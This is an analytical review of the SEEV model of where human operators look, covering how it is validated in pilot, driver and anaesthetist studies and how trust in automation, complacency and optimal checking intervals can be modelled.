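Over 20 minutes, the operator would look at the manual display for 12 minutes if the terms multiply and a little over 9 if they add. Multiplying gives a larger share to an area that is high on both scales and smaller shares to the other two. The gauge's share changes only slightly, but the difference could matter to someone judging an operator. A person who spent 29% of their time on the gauge would be above the multiplicative standard and below the additive one.

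The weights ex and v affect the predicted shares only in the additive version. When expectancy and value are multiplied, the weights scale every score by the same factor and cancel out in the division. When they are added, doubling the weight on value gives scores of 9, 6 and 5 and raises the alert panel's share to 25%. The panel's share would be 29% with all the weight on value and 17% with all of it on expectancy, so no choice of positive weights brings it down to the 13% that multiplication predicts. With good enough gaze records, researchers could therefore tell the two versions apart, provided the numbers for expectancy and value were right.

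Calling the multiplicative shares optimal also requires an assumption about the operator's goal. Suppose that the risk of missing something on a display grows steadily while the operator looks elsewhere, at a rate equal to expectancy times value, and that each look lasts equally long and resets the risk to zero. Looking in proportion to the products, 9, 4 and 2, keeps the highest risk on any display as low as possible. An operator who wanted the lowest average risk would instead look in proportion to the square roots of the products, spending 47%, 31% and 22% of the time on the three areas. These shares are very close to the additive prediction, but only because of the numbers in this example. An operator whose looking departs from the multiplicative shares may therefore be scanning sensibly for a slightly different goal.

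### What ranks leave out

A rank shows which display changes more often but not by how much. Each of Senders's four dials had twice the bandwidth of the one before, so his model gives the fastest 53% of the looks and the slowest 7%. Replacing the bandwidths with the ranks 1 to 4 would give them 40% and 10%. Four dials with bandwidths of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 Hz would have the same ranks, and so the same predicted shares of 10% to 40%, although each needs about a quarter of the looks.

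Multiplying ranks can even put areas in the wrong order. Suppose display A has an expectancy rank of 3 and a value rank of 1, while display B has a rank of 2 for both. A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the model predicts that operators will look at B more. But if A changes ten times as often as B and matters half as much, A's true product is five times B's.

The ranks also depend on which areas the modeller includes. If two displays have the same value and expectancy ranks of 1 and 2, the second gets twice as much predicted looking as the first. If the modeller adds a third display that ranks between them, the ranks become 1, 2 and 3, and the highest-ranked display gets three times as much as the lowest-ranked, though neither has changed. The four labels in MIDAS avoid this problem, since a display keeps its label when the modeller adds another. Using them still assumes that the step from low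 to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to high.

Ranking still has some advantages. An experienced pilot can probably say whether the view outside changes more often than the fuel gauge, even though it would be hard to give the view a bandwidth in hertz. If experts fix the ranks in advance, the modeller also has little room to adjust the numbers after seeing where people looked.

More detailed ratings do not necessarily improve a model's predictions. To build a second model, of road intersections, Cassavaugh and colleagues showed experienced drivers still pictures of vehicles, signs and lights and asked them to rate each object for salience, expectancy and value. The resulting model predicted other drivers' gaze no better than a model with random numbers. The researchers suggest that people may be unable to report accurately what holds their attention. They also point out that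 their scenario contained no real hazards, so drivers could dismiss most of the objects after a brief look.

### When modellers drop salience and effort

Wickens and his colleagues treated expectancy and value as knowledge-driven, because both depend on the operator's understanding of the system. They thought salience and effort pull the gaze away from the best pattern, so the expected-value version omits them. A model of what people actually do can also omit them if the people are well trained, since training should make both influences small. Byrne and Kirlik report that Wickens and colleagues left both out in their early tests with pilots.

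Another reason is to simplify the model, as Cassavaugh and colleagues did when they ignored effort and treated all objects as equally salient. The value that makes a term neutral depends on the equation. Cassavaugh and colleagues set salience to 1 because it multiplies the other terms, whereas in the additive version it would be 0. Effort is neutral at 0 in equations that subtract it, but at 1 in Norton and colleagues' version, which divides by it.

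Effort may not always count as a departure from good scanning. It is a bias only when it leads people to avoid looks that would have been worth the time. Turning to a panel behind one's shoulder takes time, and the operator can't watch anything else during the turn. It could therefore be right to check that panel a little less often than its expectancy and value suggest, as Kvålseth's model allowed.

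Salience is complicated too, because designers make important alerts bright or flashing on purpose. Byrne and Kirlik concluded from their experiment that experienced people will keep using a salient cue if it is also a good predictor. Byrne and Kirlik also cite a suggestion by Wickens and colleagues that people may look less at a place where a highly salient event could occur, which makes sense if they can count on noticing the event. In the example with three areas, the operator might hardly ever look at an alert panel that flashes brightly enough to catch the eye from anywhere on the screen. The plus sign in front of salience would then be right only while the panel is flashing, not during the long periods when it is dark.

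### From an equation to a moving eye

The calculations with three areas give long-run shares and don't track time, so they can't predict how long the operator might go without checking the gauge. Byrne and Kirlik make the same distinction when they write that SEEV is not a process model, which is a model that imitates behaviour step by step.

To get a sequence of looks, a modeller has to add a rule for choosing the next one. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, describe SEEV as four influences that guide attention together with a mechanism that chooses areas by probability. The program scores the possible destinations from the simulated eye's current area, moves the eye to one of them, and scores them again from the new position. Effort is easier to include in this simulation than in the static equation, which needs a single figure for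 each area regardless of where the eye is.

Before Gore and colleagues added SEEV to MIDAS, its simulated pilots chose where to look from a table of probabilities for each phase of flight, which an experienced airline pilot had helped develop. The table gave the captain a 5% chance of looking through the left-front window during the descent, 10% on the approach and 90% while landing. Such a table works well for reproducing a known scan, but it can't predict the scan for a new cockpit, and someone has to revise the probabilities whenever the tasks or displays change. With SEEV, the modeller marks when each task starts and ends, and the software calculates the value of each area from the active tasks.

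A simulation can also give different shares from the equation with the same scores. Suppose the products are still 9, 4 and 2, and every look lasts equally long. If the eye can choose the same area twice in a row, it spends 60%, 27% and 13% of its time on the three areas, as the equation predicts. If it has to move to a different area each time, the manual display's long-run share falls to 44%, and the other two rise to 35% and 21%. The rule raises the gauge's share by eight percentage points without any change in its expectancy or value.

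Simulations produce other predictions that researchers can compare with gaze records. N-SEEV, an extension of SEEV for noticing events, estimates how likely the gaze is to move between any two areas (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009, *N-SEEV*). It also estimates how many eye movements an operator will make before looking at a new signal.

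## How well SEEV predicts where people look

Researchers test SEEV by comparing the percent dwell times it predicts with those an eye tracker records. They usually average the recorded times across participants and compare them with the predictions in several conditions, such as the phases of a flight. Each area in each condition gives one point on a graph of predicted against observed dwell time, so four areas in five phases give 20 points. The correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance the model explains, so r = .97 and "94% of the variance" describe the same fit.

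A model's predictions can correlate highly with observed looking time and still get each display's share wrong. Suppose a model predicts that four displays will get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people's looking time, and they get 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The points lie exactly on a line, so r is 1. But people divided their gaze almost evenly, and the predictions are off by an average of eight percentage points.

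### Light aircraft and cars

The best results for SEEV come from simulations of general aviation (mostly light aircraft). In the 2003 experiment with 12 instrument-rated pilots, Wickens and colleagues found that pilots did slightly worse when they read about traffic on a cockpit display than when they heard about it. The researchers traced the difference to the time pilots spent looking down. Their expected-value model, derived from a previous experiment, explained 94% of the variance in the pilots' scanning across all conditions, and 90% in a second validation experiment.

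Using a model from earlier data leaves less room to adjust it to the new scans, but the fit in the second experiment was only four percentage points lower. Other experiments by the same group gave fits of about 80% to 95%. The 80% fit came from a comparison of ordinary air traffic control with free flight, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft themselves.

William Horrey, Wickens and Kyle Consalus tested the model on drivers in *Modeling Drivers' Visual Attention Allocation While Interacting With In-Vehicle Technologies* (2006). In two simulator experiments, people drove in traffic while doing tasks on a display inside the car. The model explained about 95% of the variance in where they looked. Drivers looked more at whichever task had priority, as SEEV predicts, but bandwidth had mixed effects. Drivers looked at the in-vehicle display more when its information changed more often,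 but they did not look at the road more when lane keeping needed more frequent corrections.

Horrey and his colleagues attributed this to peripheral vision, which is good enough for staying in lane but not for reading a display. If so, part of the expectancy term failed for one of the driver's main tasks even though the overall fit was 95%.

### An automated Boeing 747

The Boeing 747 experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens took place in a cockpit where automation does much of the flying. Pilots choose an autopilot mode on one panel, and labels on the main flight display show which mode is active. The autopilot can also change modes without pilot input, so a pilot who doesn't check the labels may be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

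*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) examined whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan badly or because they don't know what the system is likely to do. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each spent an hour flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a fixed simulator, with an experimenter as the other pilot. Controllers changed the runway, which deleted the take-off speeds, and later directed the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilot had to restore the automatic modes. At three points the researchers displayed a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice.

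The pilots watched basic flight information much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check the modes they had selected and missed changes that the autopilot made. Better scanning would have solved only part of the problem. Mumaw and Billman report that very few of the pilots who looked at a false or unsuitable mode corrected it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens blamed gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes, as well as displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see.

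*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that SEEV accounted for 75% of the variance in these pilots' dwell times, and for more than 90% in three general aviation studies.

The 75% figure is weak evidence of how well SEEV predicts looks at the mode labels, because areas that people rarely look at have little effect on a correlation. Suppose a model predicts 50%, 30% and 16% for three areas and 4% for the mode labels. If the actual figures are 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%, pilots look at the mode labels only a quarter as much as predicted, but r is still .99. Finding out whether people check the automation requires a separate result for the mode labels.

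A pilot who looks at a display for 1% of an hour-long flight looks at it for 36 seconds in total, but the percentage doesn't show whether any of those looks followed a mode change. Mumaw's team planned a separate analysis of where pilots looked after each staged event.

### Anaesthetists putting in a breathing tube

The 61 anaesthetists in the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues were 30 juniors and 31 seniors. The simulated procedure took about eight minutes and had five phases:

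1. reading the case history
2. checking the equipment
3. giving oxygen and the first drugs
4. ventilating the patient through a mask
5. inserting a breathing tube

The researchers manually assigned each fixation to the patient, the monitoring equipment, the documents, or the drugs and general equipment. These four groups of areas accounted for 91% of all looking time.

Across the 20 points, the expected-value version's predictions had a correlation of .78 with the average dwell times, explaining 61% of the variance. In an earlier study of the same procedure, the correlation was .845. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that their fit was lower partly because they stopped before the last phase, in which the ventilator takes over and the anaesthetist maintains the anaesthesia.

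The researchers also wanted to know whether anaesthetists who scanned more like the model knew more about what was happening. During the fifth phase, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats per minute and the anaesthetic machine gave an alarm. Other changes were not immediately relevant to the patient's safety: an operating light went off, a wall clock switched from analogue to digital, and a nurse put on a watch. As soon as the tube was in, they led the anaesthetist out of the room and asked 13 questions about that phase.

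Only 13 of the 61 participants noticed the drop in heart rate. On average, the group answered about half of the questions about the patient correctly. The researchers tested whether the other events had distracted the participants by running the scenario with 12 more people and leaving out most of those events, but the scores hardly changed.

The link between scanning and awareness was weak. Participants whose scans fitted the model better over all five phases scored slightly higher on the factual questions overall (a rank correlation of .293), and those whose scans fitted better in the fifth phase answered the questions about the patient slightly better (.255). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how participants ranked on the questions. These were the only significant results among six correlations, with p-values of .039 and .047, so either could easily have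 arisen by chance. An expert who read all the answers without knowing who had written them judged that 16 participants understood the patient's condition, but their scans fitted the model no better than other participants' scans.

Grundgeiger and colleagues offer several reasons why the true link might be stronger. SEEV covers only vision, and participants could have heard both the alarm and the falling heart rate. The researchers also tested awareness only once, although one specialist recommends 30 to 60 tests for a reliable measure. Six of the seven questions about the surroundings had yes-or-no answers, and average scores on the seven were close to chance. These problems would make a real link look weaker, but they also mean that the study gives little support for using a person's fit to SEEV as a measure of what that person knows.

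### When one area gets nearly all the looks

The fifth phase had one of the higher correlations in the study, at .82. But anaesthetists spent about 92% of that phase looking at the patient, because they had to guide a tube into the windpipe. They looked at the monitoring equipment, which showed the heart rate, less than 1% of the time.

When one area is so dominant, a model can correlate highly with the observed averages by doing little more than ranking that area first. For example, a hypothetical model might predict 40% of looking for the patient, 30% for the monitors, 20% for drugs and equipment and 10% for documents. Its figure for the monitors would be about 50 times the observed one, and its predictions would be wrong by an average of 26 percentage points. Its correlation with the observed averages would still be .78.

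The correlation of .82 was also calculated from only four points, and Grundgeiger and colleagues report that it was not significant (p = .18). With four points, r has to exceed .95 to be significant at the usual threshold. A model that ranked four areas at random would order them correctly one time in 24.

Individual scores are also harder to interpret when one area draws most of the looking. All participants looked mostly at the patient in this phase, so their fit scores all fell between .80 and .89. The correlation of .255 between fit and awareness therefore depends on small differences in fit, which could come from a few glances at a monitor.

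### Few points and averaged people

A correlation based on twenty points is more precise than one based on four, but it still has a wide margin of error. If the points were independent, a correlation of .78 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly .52 to .91, so the difference from the earlier study's .845 could easily be due to chance. The points are not fully independent, because the shares in each phase have to add up to about 100%, so three of them almost determine the fourth. Recording more people makes each point more accurate but doesn't increase the number of points.

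Averaging also makes a model look more accurate than it is for a typical person. In the anaesthesia study, the correlation was .78 when scanning was averaged across anaesthetists, but correlations for individuals averaged about .72 and ranged from .55 to .83. The model explained about 52% of the variance for a typical anaesthetist, compared with 61% for the group average.

Some of this difference is harmless, because one person's eight-minute record contains a lot of chance variation that averaging removes. But averaging can also hide differences in how people scan. If half of the operators spend 50% of their time on one display and 10% on another, and the rest do the opposite, the average is 30% on each. A model that predicts 30% on each would match the average exactly but be off by 20 percentage points on each display for every operator. The anaesthetists did vary a lot. While ventilating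 through the mask, the senior ones spent an average of 23% of their looking time on the monitoring equipment, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

SEEV's fit was almost identical for junior and senior anaesthetists. This could mean that SEEV describes trained people well regardless of seniority, or that the measure is too coarse to detect a difference. Grundgeiger and colleagues point out that the juniors were fully qualified doctors and that the first four phases were uneventful. Earlier research had found differences between junior and senior anaesthetists only when something went wrong, such as a severe allergic reaction.

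### Comparing SEEV with something simpler

Comparing the correlation of .78 with that of a simple guess would be a fairer test of SEEV than comparing it with zero, which is very easy to beat. Anyone could guess, without an equation or ratings, that an anaesthetist reading a case history will look at documents.

The anaesthesia data allow a rough version of this test. A rule could predict that the anaesthetist looks only at the documents while reading the case history, equally at the two groups of equipment during the equipment check, and only at the patient in the other three phases. These predictions correlate at .87 with the average dwell times in the study, compared with .78 for SEEV's.

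The rule has an unfair advantage because a good one is easy to write once the results are known. It also describes scanning poorly, predicting no looks at the monitoring equipment during mask ventilation, when anaesthetists spent 29% of their time looking at it. The correlation therefore mostly reflects knowing which area matters most in each phase. To show that bandwidth and value improve predictions, researchers would need to write down the simple rule beforehand, compare its predictions with SEEV's on the same data, and report the errors in percentage points.

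A simpler measure also predicted awareness at least as well as SEEV did. In the fifth phase, the share of time someone spent looking at the monitoring equipment correlated at .257 with their score on the questions about the patient, and the fit to SEEV correlated at .255. With the score on all the factual questions, time spent on the monitoring equipment correlated at .336, while the fit to SEEV in that phase correlated at .154, which was not significant. The strongest predictor of that score was time spent looking at things the model left out (.416), which makes sense because many of the questions were about the room.

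Grundgeiger and colleagues concluded that the more complex model, SEEV, was worth the trouble. It combines any number of areas into one score, so researchers don't have to choose a single area and ask only about what it shows. It is also based on theory and makes predictions before anyone has recorded a scan. Designers have good reason to prefer it, since a correlation with time spent on a monitor can't predict how people will scan a cockpit that doesn't exist yet. But these advantages don't show that SEEV's predictions are more accurate.

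Other models' predictions can also correlate highly with where people look. Researchers working on NASA's cockpit studies simulated airline pilots with ACT-R, a general theory of how people think and remember, and based the simulation on the pilots' need for particular pieces of information. The simulation didn't use the SEEV equation, but it explained about 85% of the variance in where pilots looked. On a harder test, predicting how often the gaze would move from each display to each of the others, it explained between 42% and 79% of the variance, depending on the condition. SEEV could accurately predict the share of time pilots spend looking at each display over the long run and still fail to predict these transitions.

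### Whether the modellers chose the numbers in advance

SEEV has many numbers for a modeller to set. Four areas need eight, a bandwidth and a value for each, which is more than enough to match four shares of looking time that add up to 100%. A close match would then show only that the modeller had found suitable numbers. The test is harder when the same numbers have to work in several conditions, or when the modeller has to choose them before seeing the data.

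In their 2009 work, Wickens and colleagues adjusted some of SEEV's settings so that the model reproduced the shares of looking recorded in earlier studies of general aviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set the bandwidth and value of the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, to 0.7, and those of the view through the window to 0.3. This was a reasonable way to prepare the model for predicting missed events, which they did next, but its agreement with the earlier scans can't count as evidence for SEEV.

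The 2003 experiments are good evidence against this criticism, since a model derived from one set of data explained most of the variance in others. The anaesthesia study is too, and Grundgeiger and colleagues stress that fixing the numbers in advance allows SEEV to make specific predictions. The fit of .78 is lower than those for general aviation, but it may be a more realistic guide to what a designer can expect in a new setting.

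The new data in the 2003 paper are good evidence that the numbers carry over from one general aviation experiment to another. Because the data came from the same research group and the same kind of flying, they are weaker evidence that a different team could choose good numbers for a different workplace.

The 2003 paper and the anaesthesia study both tested the expected-value version, so a good fit in those studies supports only two of SEEV's four inputs, expectancy and value. *A Methodical Approach for Developing Valid Human Performance Models* (2011), a paper on NASA's MIDAS simulation, gives the equation with all four inputs and describes SEEV as "extensively validated". That description is fair for expectancy and value in the routine work of trained people, but dwell-time tests provide much less evidence for salience and effort.

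### Why the fit was lower in the 747

Some researchers reported the correlation (r) and others reported variance explained, so the results look more alike than they are. The table puts them on the same scale.

| Setting | Variance explained | r |
|---|---|---|
| General aviation simulator, 2003 | 94% | .97 |
| General aviation, second experiment | 90% | .95 |
| Driving simulator | about 95% | .97 |
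| Automated Boeing 747 simulator | 75% | .87 |
| Simulated anaesthesia | 61% | .78 |

These results don't establish that SEEV works less well when automation does the flying, because the two kinds of flight differed in many other ways. The 747 crews were airline pilots who had to handle an hour of staged problems, some of which involved false information on the displays. The general aviation pilots had a different aircraft and different tasks. Automation could still reduce the fit, because a pilot who relies on the autopilot may check some instruments less than SEEV predicts from their bandwidth and value. But the fit was even lower for the anaesthetists, who did most of their procedure by hand.

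The areas researchers choose can also change the fit. For the 747 study, Mumaw lists seven areas on the main flight display alone, including one for each of three kinds of mode label. Eye trackers make more mistakes when areas are small and close together, and bandwidth and value are harder to rate correctly for a single label than for a whole display. Merging the seven areas into one hides any errors in how the model divides looks among them. So a model can seem to fit one cockpit better than another only because the modeller used larger areas there.

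To test whether automation was responsible, researchers could ask the same pilots to fly the same route with the autopilot on and off, using the same areas of interest both times. They would have to set the bandwidths and values for each flight in advance, because the autopilot changes the pilot's tasks. Pilots must watch the attitude indicator constantly when steering by hand, for example, but not when supervising an autopilot. If the fit were still worse with the autopilot on, the error in each area would show whether pilots were neglecting the raw instruments, the mode labels or something else.

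## How trusted automation changes the predicted scan, and when looking less is a mistake

SEEV has no term for trust. Given the same displays, tasks and weights, it predicts the same scan for a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely and for one who expects it to fail. To predict different scans, a modeller has to express trust as a change in salience, effort, expectancy or value.

### Where trust enters the equation

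Trust most obviously affects expectancy. An operator who trusts an alert panel to report every fault doesn't expect the gauge to show a fault that the panel has missed. The gauge's bandwidth stays the same, because the pointer moves just as much whether or not a machine is monitoring it. A modeller who estimates expectancy from bandwidth will therefore predict that automation doesn't change how much the operator looks at the gauge. To predict an effect, the modeller has to redefine expectancy as how often the operator expects the gauge to show something the panel hasn't reported.

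A descriptive model should base expectancy on how much the operator trusts the panel, whereas a prescriptive model should base it on how often the panel actually misses a fault. If the panel misses one fault in ten, the prescriptive model should use that rate even for an operator who believes it misses none. Comparing the two predicted scans gives an estimate of how much looking the operator has given up because of misplaced trust.

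Value is harder to adjust, because it depends on both the importance of a task and the display's relevance to it. Trust shouldn't change the importance, since an engine fire is just as serious when there is a good alarm. But the gauge may become less relevant once the panel serves the same task. For example, a pilot needs the airspeed reading to set the engine thrust by hand, but not when automation sets it. Lowering both expectancy and relevance because "the panel will catch it" counts the same belief twice and exaggerates the effect of trust.

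The cue's salience adds to the effect, because an operator who can count on noticing a bright alert may ignore both the gauge and the panel until the alert goes off. The gauge is then worth checking again, at least for someone who wants to confirm the alert. In Sato and colleagues' task, most of the warnings were real, so a fault on one of the gauges was much more likely once the box turned red. Trust may therefore reduce looking mainly while the box is green. Percent dwell time for the whole session combines these green periods with the moments after a warning.

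An operator who trusts the automation expects to gain less from looking at the raw data, so the effort of looking, which trust doesn't change, is harder to justify.

### The three displays once the operator trusts the panel

In the earlier example, an operator divided their gaze among a manual task display, a raw gauge and an alert panel. If the operator comes to trust the panel and the gauge's expectancy falls from 2 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the gauge's product falls from 4 to 1 and its sum from 4 to 2.5. The table also shows the results if the gauge's expectancy falls to zero.

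| Gauge's expectancy | Rule | Manual display | Raw gauge | Alert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Multiply | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 0.5 | Multiply | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 0 | Multiply | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | Add | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 | Add | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| 0 | Add | 55% | 18% | 27% |

If the model multiplies expectancy and value, trust cuts the predicted time on the gauge from 5 minutes 20 seconds in every 20 minutes to 1 minute 40 seconds. If it adds them, the time falls only from about 6 minutes to a little over 4. Most of the saved time goes to the manual display.

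The two versions differ most when failures are very rare. At zero expectancy, the multiplicative version predicts that the operator will never look at the gauge, however serious a missed fault would be. The additive version still predicts that the operator will spend 18% of the time looking at it, because the gauge's value is unchanged. That seems too much for a display that the operator is certain will show nothing new. Real behaviour is probably between the two. Researchers could test this by varying how often the automation fails and measuring whether the time spent looking at the gauge falls towards zero or levels off.

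No real automation has a failure rate of zero, but the multiplicative version predicts almost no looking well before the rate gets that low. If an expectancy of 2 stands for two events a minute, and the panel misses one fault in a hundred hours, the gauge's expectancy is about 0.00017. The model predicts a one-second look about every nine hours, so a missed fault would go unnoticed for more than four hours on average.

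The usual rating scales can't represent failures this rare. In MIDAS, the lowest rating above zero is 0.333, and the lowest expert ranking is 1. If the gauge were given an expectancy of 1 and the other numbers were left unchanged, its share would stay at 15% whether the panel missed a fault every hour or every year.

Trust can reduce looking at a gauge more when the gauge takes effort to see. Suppose the operator has to open a separate page to reach it, and the modeller subtracts 2 from the gauge's score for the effort. In the additive version, the gauge's share then falls from 18% to 5% when the operator comes to trust the panel. This is a drop of about 70%, compared with about 30% when the gauge was easy to see. If this is right, designers who move raw data to a secondary page because the automation is reliable will make operators' checking much more sensitive to trust. But the prediction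 depends on subtracting effort. Norton and colleagues' version divides by effort instead, so the extra effort would hardly change the proportional effect of trust.

### Attention that goes to other tasks

In this example, the operator can look at the gauge much less often only because there is something else to look at. Competition between tasks is also central to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, where Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. In their model, the size of this shift depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

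Much of the evidence comes from the gauge task. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people used a joystick and managed fuel tanks by hand while automation dealt with faults on the gauges. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were missing far more of the automation's failures than the others. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very well regardless of the automation's reliability.

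SEEV can explain why the second task matters so much. In the three-display example, a trusting operator spends 33% of their time on the gauge under the multiplicative rule when the manual display is removed. If each look lasts one second, they look at the gauge every three seconds. With the manual display back, the share falls to 8%, or one look every 12 seconds. Trust reduces the gauge's share in both cases, but it can make the operator miss a ten-second fault only when the manual display is present.

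A low failure rate can't fully explain the 1993 result. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the experiment with 24 new participants and compared only the blocks in which the automation was highly reliable. Failures were equally common for everyone in these blocks, but participants whose automation had sometimes been less reliable detected significantly more of them. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the automation left 2 uncorrected at high reliability and 7 at low. Over 12 blocks, participants with constant high reliability faced 24 failures, and those with changing reliability faced 54. Participants apparently based their expectations on this longer history, so a modeller who set expectancy from the current failure rate would wrongly predict the same scanning for both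 groups.

The position of the gauges doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In separate 1997 experiments, Duley, Singh and their colleagues put the automated task in the middle of the screen, where it took little effort to see, but participants still missed failures. Evidently, people don't always attend to a display just because it is near the centre of gaze.

Operators may also find it hard to correct an expectancy that is too low. Bagheri and Jamieson never told participants when they had missed a failure, and the pointer reset itself after ten seconds. Participants who rarely looked therefore saw few failures and had little reason to look more. This may partly explain why simple practice doesn't remove complacency, since people who practice with good automation mostly learn that it works.

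Moving some attention from the gauges to the joystick is sensible if the automation rarely fails and the joystick needs constant correction, so none of this shows that the shift is a mistake.

### Why a missed failure doesn't prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency means looking too seldom, regardless of what the operator misses. Nobody can show that an operator is complacent, they argued, without first specifying the best rate of looking. An operator with several displays can't watch them all at once, so even one who follows the best possible schedule will miss some events. Bagheri and Jamieson took up the argument in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* because earlier researchers, including Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, had relied mainly on how many failures people detected.

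Moray later called operators complacent if they look less often than is optimal and sceptical if they look more often. He called those who look at the optimal rate "eutectic", a term he borrowed from chemistry.

It is hard to tell from a few failures whether an operator checks the gauges often enough. Suppose that each failure lasts ten seconds, and that an operator's other tasks make it best to glance at the gauges every 12.5 seconds. An operator who does this will catch 80% of failures, but if there are two failures in a block, they will miss at least one in 36% of blocks. A second operator who glances only every 20 seconds will catch half the failures, but will catch both in a quarter of blocks and seem perfectly vigilant. Telling the two operators apart requires either many failures or a record of their eye movements.

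Accident investigators seldom have either. They start from an event that someone missed, and often call the cause complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a British review of accidents and near misses involving railway track workers since 2005. The review recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of cases, more than any other factor. The article also reports a complaint that a widely used system for classifying human error lists complacency without defining it.

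In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for a missed signal when the cause may be poor design. If a designer gives one operator three demanding tasks and an alarm that sometimes fails, the operator will inevitably miss some failures.

### How often to check reliable automation

A simple inspection model can be used to calculate a standard. Suppose that the automation fails at random, on average λ times an hour, and that the operator can detect a failure only by looking at the gauge, which always reveals it. Each look causes a loss c, because it takes attention from something else. A failure causes a loss K for every hour that it goes undetected.

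If the operator looks every T hours, the looks cost c/T per hour. On average, a failure begins halfway between two looks and lasts T/2 hours before the operator finds it, so undetected failures cost λKT/2 per hour. The total is

cost per hour = c/T + λKT/2

Looking less often reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

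T = √(2c/λK)

With c = 1 and K = 50, the results are as follows:

| Failures per hour | Best interval between looks | Average time a failure goes undetected | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 0.1 | 38 minutes | 19 minutes | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 |

With one failure per hundred hours, the best operator takes an hour on average to notice a failure. Looking more often would cost more than it saved, so this delay is not complacency, though an investigator might call it that. An operator who kept looking every 12 minutes would be sceptical in Moray's sense, and the total cost would be about 5 per hour instead of 1, nearly all of it from unnecessary looks. An operator who looked only every 20 hours would be complacent, and would also have a total cost of about 5 per hour, nearly all of it from undetected failures.

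Because of the square root in the formula, looking should fall more slowly than the failure rate. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the operator should look a tenth as often. The multiplicative version of SEEV would reduce looking much more. If the gauge already gets only a small share of looking, dividing its expectancy by 100 also divides its share by about 100, which would stretch a 12-minute interval between looks to 20 hours. This version is therefore a poor standard for monitoring very reliable automation, at least when a failure persists until someone finds it. An operator could look far more often than this standard requires and still be complacent.

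The best interval also depends on the cost of a failure and the cost of a look. If a failure costs 5,000 an hour instead of 50, the operator of the most reliable system should go back to looking every 12 minutes, so rare failures alone don't justify looking less. The cost of a look rises when the operator's other tasks get harder, and if it goes from 1 to 4, the best interval doubles. So some of the shift that Parasuraman and Manzey describe is what a good operator should do under heavy load.

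Small departures from the optimum matter little. An operator who waits twice as long as they should between looks increases their total loss by only 25%. With enough data, researchers could find that people look statistically significantly less often than the optimum, even though the difference has almost no practical effect.

Mistaken beliefs about reliability can raise the cost much more. Suppose an operator thinks the automation fails once in a hundred hours when it really fails every hour. Looking every two hours would be sensible for the believed failure rate, but at the true rate the cost is about 50 per hour, five times the minimum. This operator balances the costs correctly but trusts the automation too much, so practice in scanning would help only if it also corrected the belief.

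### A model in which reliability makes no difference

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that the best rate of looking in the gauge task was, surprisingly, almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%.

They assumed that each look takes one second and that the operator can look at only one task at a time. If x, y and z are the numbers of looks per second at the gauges, the joystick task and the fuel tanks, then x + y + z can't exceed 1. Each task has a cost that falls from 1 when the operator never looks to 0 when they look constantly:

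total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

The three penalties are the share of automation failures the operator misses, the share of time the aircraft spends outside its target area, and the share of time the fuel is outside its limits.

To measure how quickly each cost falls, the researchers had people look at one task at a time in step with a metronome. Five people did this for the joystick task and three for the fuel tanks. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of results and found the combination of looking rates with the lowest total cost.

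| Automation reliability | Gauges | Joystick task | Fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 23.2% of looks | 65.1% | 11.7% |
| 56.25% | 22.8% of looks | 65.4% | 11.8% |

In both cases the operator should look at the gauges a little more often than once every four and a half seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson point out that participants could not keep to this schedule exactly, because they sometimes had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. They intended the schedule as a reference for comparing strategies.

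Reliability drops out of the model mainly because the model penalizes the share of failures missed. A ten-second failure is equally easy to catch whether it is one of two in a block or one of seven, so the share that someone misses depends only on how often they look. Bagheri and Jamieson set the same penalty for missing all the failures in a block at both levels of reliability. Missing one failure out of two therefore carries a penalty of 0.5, while missing one out of seven carries about 0.14. Failures are three and a half times as rare with the more reliable automation, but each one matters three and a half times as much, so the two effects cancel exactly.

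In the inspection model, every failure does the same harm per hour, so rarer failures do less harm in total and justify fewer looks. Each look also carries a penalty. Bagheri and Jamieson's model has no direct penalty for what they call "looking for nothing". The only drawback of looking at the gauges is that it takes time from the other two tasks, and the operator in the model has enough time to do all three almost perfectly.

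The ten-second limit also matters. Suppose each look carries a penalty of 1 and each missed failure a penalty of 50, regardless of how many failures there are. Looking every ten seconds catches every failure, and the looks in a ten-minute block add up to a penalty of 60.

| Automation failures in ten minutes | Look every 10 seconds | Look every 20 seconds | Never look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 205 | 350 |
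| 2 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

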